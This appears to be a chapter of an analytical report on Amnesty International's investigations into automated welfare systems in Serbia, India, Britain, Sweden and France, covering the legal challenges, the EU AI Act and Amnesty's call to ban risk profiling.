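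Appealing is difficult because claimants have only 15 days to do it, and some told Amnesty they never received a written decision. Those who miss the deadline must wait three months to reapply. Amnesty concludes that the registry may discriminate indirectly against Roma because they more often have outdated records and informal earnings. This explanation is convincing, but nobody outside the government has figures on the ethnicity of the people the registry flags.

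It is unclear how many people lost assistance because of the registry. *Serbia, algorithmic discrimination rehearsals* (European Data Journalism Network, 2022) reported that over 22,000 people had stopped receiving benefits by December 2022. By August 2023 there were 176,000 recipients, 35,000 fewer than when the law took effect. Amnesty acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of the decline the registry caused. Its figures also show a fall from 268,000 in 2018 to about 210,000 in 2020, before the registry existed. The number then hardly changed until March 2022. The timing of the later decline fits Amnesty's explanation, but the earlier fall shows that numbers can drop this fast without a registry. The ministry attributes the decline to better living standards, although the share of people in absolute poverty stayed at about 7 per cent.

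The World Bank gave expert guidance and funded the registry as part of an €82.6 million loan. RFE/RL reported that the Bank promotes such systems as a "tool for inclusion". Amnesty asked the Bank five times for an interview about its role and any human rights checks it had made, and later sent it the findings, but got no reply. Serbia had copied parts of the Danish system, although Denmark spends far more on benefits.

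Independent reporting supports Amnesty's basic account. Months before Amnesty published, Context's *As Serbia adopts digital welfare system, the poorest miss out* described a single mother in Belgrade who lost her benefits under the new system. The A 11 Initiative was still documenting errors two years into the law, and wanted it abolished. Its *Two years of the Social Card law* describes a man whose recorded monthly income implied that he had collected and sold 22 tons of cardboard by himself.

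### India: matching records in Telangana

The Serbian errors began in the source records or in how officials classified a payment. In Telangana, a state in southern India, software also has to match records that belong to the same person, and it can make mistakes even when every record is accurate. The state has used its system, Samagra Vedika, since 2016, according to Amnesty International's *India/Global* (2024). The system combines data on pensions, land, housing, electricity, ration cards and vehicles to check eligibility and find duplicate claims.

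The technique is called entity resolution, and Amnesty International (2024) explains it in a technical study of Samagra Vedika. India's databases often record the same name in different spellings, so software that looked only for exact matches would miss many links. In a hypothetical case, a labourer named Ramesh Kumar applies for subsidised food, and another Ramesh Kumar in the same district owns a car. If the software links their records, the labourer's family could lose food aid.

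1. The software cleans the records and groups similar ones together. It has to narrow the search because n records make n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which would make about 72 quadrillion pairs. The two men share a name and a district, so their records land in the same group.
2. Within each group, the software compares pairs of records field by field. The names are identical and the addresses similar. The vehicle record has no date of birth, so the field that would best separate the two men is missing.
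3. A model combines the comparisons into a score for how likely the records are to belong to one person. The pair scores 0.86. The state has set the threshold at 0.80, so the software treats the records as a match.
4. The software merges the matching records into one profile. The labourer now appears to own a car, and the state applies its eligibility rule and refuses his family food aid.

The scores here are invented, because the state has not disclosed its threshold or the details of the software's design. A threshold of 0.90 would have spared this family, but the software would then have missed more real duplicates. Amnesty argues that a government seeking savings has an incentive to set the threshold low. It notes that Telangana put financial savings first in a presentation to the World Bank and mentioned false accusations only much later. That order may hint at the state's priorities,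 but it doesn't show where the state set the threshold. If the vehicle register held dates of birth, the software could make fewer errors of both kinds, and if an official visited the family before refusing the claim, the family need not lose any food because of a wrong match.

Journalists, not Amnesty, found the people the system had harmed. In January 2024, Al Jazeera, in partnership with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, published an investigation based on testimony from dozens of people and documents obtained through India's right to information law. It reported that the system had attributed assets such as cars to the wrong people, who then lost benefits. Officials relied so heavily on the system that they refused to reverse its results when people brought contrary evidence. Amnesty explained the technology behind these failures and tried to test it.

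The researchers spent 2023 working on an audit of Samagra Vedika. They could not get access to the system itself, so they planned to test EntityMatch, the general matching product it is based on, made by the Indian company Posidex Technologies. They would have submitted invented records containing known duplicates and non-duplicates, then varied the records and counted the mistakes. This would have shown how accurately the software found duplicates, whether it excluded eligible families arbitrarily, and whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others. Journalists and independent researchers had already revealed the structure of the state's data through information requests, so the test records could have resembled real ones.

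The audit failed because EntityMatch cost too much. A buyer might also have had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Public authorities refused to release the source code or data, saying the private company had rights over them. Indian law allows trade secrets to be disclosed when a larger public interest requires it, but the authority had not considered whether this applied. Posidex did not respond to Amnesty's findings before publication.

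Even a completed audit would not have answered the main question of how many families wrongly lost food aid. It could have shown that EntityMatch confuses certain kinds of names, but Telangana might have used different settings, fields or checks. To count these families, researchers would need the state's own decisions and a way to verify them.

Other Indian states, including Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, have introduced similar systems. After the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Amnesty International USA wrote that Amnesty had documented in 2024 how Telangana's system excludes thousands of people. This overstates Amnesty's role, because the evidence of exclusion in the 2024 study came from Al Jazeera.

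### Britain: claiming online and counting wages

Amnesty International's *Too much technology, not enough empathy*, published in July 2025, examines a whole benefits administration, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. It covers people who struggle to claim benefits as well as those who lose money. The department runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability. The press releases quote Imogen Richmond-Bishop, an Amnesty researcher on technology and social rights, and do not mention the Lab.

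The evidence comes from questionnaires and focus groups conducted with claimants and welfare advisers between October 2024 and January 2025. Sen (2025), in *UK*, counts 782 participants. Amnesty International UK counts 783 and says all of them were interviewed, which makes the research sound more intensive than it was. "Social Insecurity", a broader report on British benefits from earlier in 2025, uses the same evidence.

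Amnesty International UK's *Scotland* reports that 52 per cent of the 416 claimants who answered a question about access found it difficult or very difficult to get social security. Sixty-four per cent of advisers reported difficulty in getting information about Universal Credit. Both figures suggest a serious problem, but neither shows how much of it was due to technology. A claimant might have struggled with a website, a telephone queue, a medical assessment or the rules. People with bad experiences may also have been more willing to answer.

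The focus groups and interviews show more clearly how online claiming excludes people. One woman, who described herself as "quite illiterate", could not open the letters sent to her phone and could not afford a tablet. Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024) identifies similar barriers in other countries, including websites that disabled people cannot use and the cost of data.

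The department declined to comment on the substance before publication. It later replied that people can claim both benefits by phone and that it offers sign-language and other services, according to Big Issue's *DWP’s 'unhealthy' AI obsession is trapping people in poverty, Amnesty report finds*. This weakens any suggestion that claimants must use the internet, but Amnesty also objects to the quality of the alternatives. Claimants described long waits on the phone, and Amnesty wants alternatives that work as well as the website.

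Automated income calculation can hurt people who have no trouble going online. *Universal Credit and automated decision making* explains that, for employees, the department takes earnings from the tax authority's records and adjusts each monthly payment automatically. But many people are not paid by the month. A worker who earns £900 every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so in at least one monthly period the system records £1,800 and her benefit falls, even though her pay has not risen. Universal Credit arrives after the period it covers, so the smaller payment may come in a month when she has only one wage to live on.

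Human Rights Watch described such an error in 2020, when the system wrongly calculated that a claimant called Janet had earned twice her usual wage. The department told Big Issue that monthly assessment was meant to "mirror the world of work". That defence fails for people who are not paid monthly, which is common in low-paid jobs. Unlike in Serbia, where the recorded incomes were false, this error can occur even when the wage records are entirely correct, because the fault lies in the rule for assigning wages to months.

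Amnesty's report builds on this earlier work and on academic studies, including University of Edinburgh's *Automating Universal Credit research cited in major reports*. A separate three-year investigation by Child Poverty Action Group found that claimants routinely lack basic information about how the department worked out their payments, according to Computer Weekly's *Charity demands transparency in digital universal credit system*. Without this information, a claimant may see that her payment has fallen but not be able to find the mistake. The privacy campaign medConfidential (2020) wrote that the group had also recently won a court case against the department over pay dates.

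The department maintains that its staff make every decision about entitlement or payment, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*. That is hard to reconcile with the automatic monthly adjustment, unless "decision" excludes the calculation that sets the amount. Amnesty found that automated checks on income and immigration status often had very little human oversight. In the same month, the privacy group Big Brother Watch provided evidence from internal documents it had obtained. They showed statistically significant bias in a model that scores almost a million requests a year for advance payments of Universal Credit. Because the department made these measurements itself, they are stronger evidence about bias than a survey could be.

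Amnesty International's *Using technology in the UK* (2025), a simple-language version of the report, accepts that better use of some technology could help to include people. It asks the government to review the department's systems, scrap those that violate rights and let people challenge automated decisions. In May 2025 a minister, Alison McGovern, had noted Amnesty's recommendations when answering a parliamentary question about "Social Insecurity" (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025), but the department has since continued to automate. In October, The Canary (2025) reported a National Audit Office finding that the department expected to save more than £13.6 billion by 2030 by tackling fraud and error, and that the government was expanding its use of data analytics and machine learning.

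## What the investigations changed, and the call for a ban

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency switched off the model that Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet had tested, while British officials continued automating. The shutdown is the clearest success among the cases Amnesty has campaigned on, although the journalists did most of the investigative work.

### Sweden: a shutdown without a ruling

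On 27 November 2024, Amnesty called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. Amnesty's part in the investigation was to review the journalists' analysis and method and to discuss the findings in terms of human rights, according to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024). The agency sent the parents with the highest scores straight to its control department, whose investigators assumed criminal intent from the start. They could search a parent's social media accounts, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours.

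Earlier warnings had not stopped the system. The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat people equally, and in 2020 a former data protection officer at the agency warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry on 19 June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse Reports article among the reasons for the inquiry and does not mention Amnesty. IMY asked what personal data the agency used, how any algorithm worked, and whether the agency had assessed the risks to data protection. IMY also noted that it could issue a reprimand, order changes or impose a fine.

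The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case on 18 November. Its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), explains that the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended and that the agency had no current plans to resume it. IMY did not rule on whether the model had been lawful. The decision therefore gives wrongly selected parents no finding to support a claim, and it does not forbid the agency from using the model again.

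The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped so it could check whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It added that employers now supply data on absences, which it expects to make its checks fairly accurate. It did not credit the inquiry, but the timing suggests the inquiry mattered. The agency kept the model for eight months after the journalists published, then dropped it about six weeks after IMY's letter. The journalists prompted that letter, and Lighthouse Reports had gone to court twice during the investigation. Amnesty provided one of the eight expert reviewers and made a public demand, so it deserves a small share of the credit.

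Försäkringskassan dropped one model but still uses risk profiles. Its 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, describes them as an integral part of its work. The agency uses one for sick pay and is piloting another, aimed at a small group that it believes receives most of the deliberately wrong payments. It also supports proposals that would give it more scope to process personal data. Sweden's human rights institute, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, welcomed better data management but warned of the risks of expanding data analysis and selection at the same time.

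### France: a case before the Council of State

Amnesty's French section joined a lawsuit to end the scoring. On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations led by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, took CNAF to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The other applicants include groups for disabled people, unemployed people, social workers and lawyers. According to a later brief by La Quadrature du Net, they want the court to annul an implicit decision that CNAF's director made on 16 September 2024. French law often treats an authority's silence as a refusal, which the people who made the request can challenge.

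The coalition relies partly on Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Human investigators decide whether a French household must repay money, so the argument depends on treating the score, or the selection that follows from it, as a decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. CNAF's investigators also act on the score, but it is debatable whether selection for a check has a serious enough effect.

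The coalition also argues that the processing is disproportionate and indirectly discriminatory, and that targeting single-parent families discriminates directly by sex. Direct discrimination is harder to establish than indirect discrimination here, because not all single parents are women, although most are.

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new model it had started using that month. Five days later it filed a court brief that still defended secrecy for the current version and did not mention the publication, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). By then the coalition had given the court an internal CNAF study from 2025. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) describes the study as recognising the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

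CNAF publicly points to a charter on algorithms and an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations. It also reported detecting €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. That total covers all of CNAF's detection work, so it does not show how well the model chooses whom to check.

The lawsuit may have influenced the new model before any judgment. At a meeting in November 2025, the ethics group discussed the high risk of litigation over such models in Europe, according to notes by CNAF (2025). The notes also record that since 2017 the Council of Europe has encouraged authorities to select people at random instead of targeting them, or at least to justify targeting very rigorously. The group expected that CNAF would struggle to avoid a debate about random checks.

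Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. France's rights ombudsman and a coalition of intervenors led by the CGT trade union also made submissions. The coalition wants the Council of State to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would guide courts across the Union. La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* gave spring 2026 as the expected date for a hearing, but there appears to have been no judgment by early December.

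### The AI Act and the claim of social scoring

Amnesty also campaigned on the EU's AI Act, in a coalition led by European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups. The Act meets, in weaker form, some of the demands Amnesty made after the Dutch scandal. Systems that public authorities use to decide access to essential benefits count as high-risk. Authorities must assess the effect of these systems on fundamental rights before using them, and must register their use. People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions. Amnesty also wanted general bans on using nationality or its proxies in fraud scoring and on using self-learning algorithms in public decisions about people's rights, but the Act includes neither.

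Few of these duties have clearly taken effect. The Act's prohibitions, including the one on social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025, as has a duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they use. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The original law also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply. An agency might also argue that a model for choosing whom to check does not decide access to a benefit.

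The prohibition on social scoring therefore matters more for now. Amnesty argued in *Coded Injustice* that the Danish fraud models fall under it, but the Danish agency denies this. The prohibition has several elements, and it covers only systems that meet all of them.

| Element of the prohibition | The Danish models | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system evaluates or classifies people | Models score benefit recipients | Yes, at least for "Really Single" |
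| The evaluation covers a period of time | Inputs include marital history and length of stay | Probably |
| It uses social behaviour or personal characteristics | Inputs include living arrangements and citizenship | Yes |
| The score leads to unfavourable treatment | A high score can lead to an investigation | Disputed |
| The treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the data, or is unjustified or disproportionate | This depends on the input and on how intrusive the investigation is | Unproven |

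Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions, being singled out for extra inspection counts as unfavourable treatment even if the person loses no money. This weakens the agency's best defence on that point, which is that caseworkers review every case first.

The last element is harder for Amnesty to prove. "Really Single" uses the number of rooms in a home and the people registered there, which bear on whether a claimant lives alone and so are clearly relevant to the benefit. "Model Abroad" uses citizenship, which is much less relevant to where a pensioner lives. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example of an irrelevant input, the nationality of a claimant's spouse, but they allow agencies to use relevant and lawfully collected data to detect benefit fraud. Amnesty's claim is therefore weak for "Really Single" and plausible for "Model Abroad", although the redacted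 papers do not show how much citizenship affects the score.

Two weeks after publishing the Danish report, Amnesty was more cautious about Sweden. The Lab's David Nolan said that the prohibition's "vague framing" and Försäkringskassan's secrecy made it difficult to classify the Swedish system. But the agency acknowledged in its 2026 report that the prohibition limits the information it can use in risk profiles to detect fraud.

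### The argument of "Automating Suspicion"

Amnesty stopped relying on case-by-case objections in June 2026, when it published *Automating Suspicion*, a report led by its Dutch section. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agencies cannot reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud.
2. Data about the past carries past discrimination into new profiles.
3. Finding more violations than random checks would find does not show that profiling is necessary.
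4. Technical corrections and human review do not remove the discrimination.
5. Risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration therefore violates human rights law, and states must ban it.

The ban would cover simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Until legislation is in place, Amnesty wants authorities to stop using these systems. It also wants an end to their development, production and sale, according to Amnesty International's *Global*. Amnesty would allow profiling with safeguards in other fields.

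Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications from 1965 to 2026 and consulted nine academic experts, all based in the Global North. Seven experts, including some of those nine, reviewed the text. The researchers also looked for findings more favourable to prediction and discussed them with academics who held such views. They did not investigate any new individual cases, so the report combines a review of existing research with a legal argument. Its case for a ban depends on how far findings about particular systems apply to all such systems.

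Agencies rarely know whether someone intended to cheat, so they often train models on substitutes for fraud, such as mistakes in claims. The Swedish agency's rule of counting wrongly paid days shows how arbitrary such a substitute can be. Amnesty maintains that good enough data for predicting fraud "does not and will never exist".

But an agency can try to predict overpayments instead, and an investigation can often establish whether one occurred. The French model apparently found them at more than twice the rate of random checks. The Swedish agency also reports that its pilot led to higher repayment demands and a larger share of police reports than its ordinary checks, but it gives no figures for either, and a police report does not prove fraud. This premise is therefore a good reason not to label people as likely fraudsters, but a weaker reason to stop agencies from ranking claims by likely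 error. Amnesty answers that judging people by a pattern that holds for their group will still misjudge many of them, and that being selected makes people suspects in practice. How far selection does so depends on the check, because a letter asking every selected family to confirm its income is less accusatory than a visit from an inspector who counts toothbrushes.

If past checks discriminated against some groups, a model trained on them will send officials back to the groups they already checked most, where they will find more violations. Deleting ethnicity from the data does not solve this, because living arrangements, spending or missed medical appointments can act as proxies for it.

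Random checks can break this loop, because officials look at every group at the same rate. A model trained on the Swedish random sample would have had little reason to flag women more often than men. But Amnesty also rejects random samples as a basis for risk profiles, arguing that a real difference in error rates can itself result from discrimination. For example, migrants who can find only irregular work might misreport their income more often. A random sample would record that difference accurately, and a model trained on it would still subject migrants to more checks.

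Without a model, officials might choose whom to investigate even less fairly. Dutch staff investigated every applicant with Ghanaian nationality without using a learning algorithm. In France, police trigger several thousand benefit checks a year and need only suspect that someone is claiming unlawfully, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), which challenged the arrangement in court in November. The group says the practice particularly targets young people from racialised minorities and residents of poor neighbourhoods. Amnesty responds that a model makes such prejudice look objective and makes officials harder to hold to account. Still, outsiders can test a model if they obtain its code and outcomes, whereas an official's hunch may leave no record. A ban would also need to limit officials' discretion, or it could make the discrimination harder to detect.

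Governments often defend a model by comparing it with random selection. Amnesty considers this comparison shallow, because finding more violations does not show that profiling reduces fraud or achieves any wider social aim. It wants governments to show that a model is necessary by defining the benefit they expect, explaining how the model's predictions would produce it, and providing evidence that they do.

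Replacing the model with random checks can burden more people who owe nothing. If checks find overpayments at the French rates, about 35 per cent with the model and 15 per cent at random, finding 1,000 overpaid households would take about 2,860 checks with the model and 6,670 at random. The number of checked households that owed nothing would rise from about 1,860 to 5,670. This comparison is rough, and the increase would be smaller if the agency kept the number of checks fixed and accepted finding fewer overpayments. With the model, 65,000 of every 100,000 checks would fall on households that owed nothing, compared with 85,000 at random.

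Amnesty replies that, under human rights law, a lower total number of needless checks cannot justify concentrating them on people who already face discrimination. This argument is strong if the model selects people by citizenship or disability, but less convincing if the model relies on facts closely connected to the benefit claim and spreads its mistakes evenly.

Amnesty distinguishes profiling from checks based on a person's own conduct that "concretely indicates fraud", so random selection is not the only alternative to profiling. The Swedish sick pay profile is a borderline case. It compares a person's sick pay with the wages an employer reports for the same period, and an overlap is evidence about that person rather than about people who resemble them. But as with the Serbian car records, two databases may conflict only because one is wrong. If a ban pushed agencies towards matching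 records, claimants would still need a way to correct errors before losing money.

**Safeguards.** Amnesty argues that fairness measures turn a social problem into a statistical one, and that human review comes too late because the system has already singled the person out. Reviewers may also trust the computer too readily, a risk known as automation bias that Försäkringskassan also recognises. These are good reasons not to rely on human review alone, but they do not show that every safeguard must fail. An agency could exclude inputs not clearly connected to a benefit, measure each group's errors against random checks, and stop using a model whose burden it could not justify.

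Under the legal test Amnesty applies, unequal treatment is lawful if it has a reasonable and objective justification. The test is especially strict for grounds such as race, where the law presumes that no such justification exists. A profile that passed an independent audit might meet the test, particularly if it led only to a light check. Amnesty concludes that no profile in these fields can pass, because the harm is grave and the benefits are doubtful. But in its own summary, Amnesty calls the effectiveness of risk profiling "at best, subject to debate". That is a reason to make governments prove their case and to suspend systems until they do, but it does not establish that no government could.

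Some Dutch bodies would allow profiling under certain conditions. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has published a framework for judging when a risk profile discriminates, implying that some profiles do not. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that reviews algorithms, advised in 2023 that profiling could, under strict conditions, be an acceptable way to select welfare recipients for re-examination. Amnesty responds to such proposals that technical safeguards get in the way of effective measures such as bans.

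Governments do not appear to have replied publicly to *Automating Suspicion*, and Computer Weekly's coverage included no official response. The Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven profiling for fraud in May 2026, the month before Amnesty published the report, so it was not responding to Amnesty's findings.
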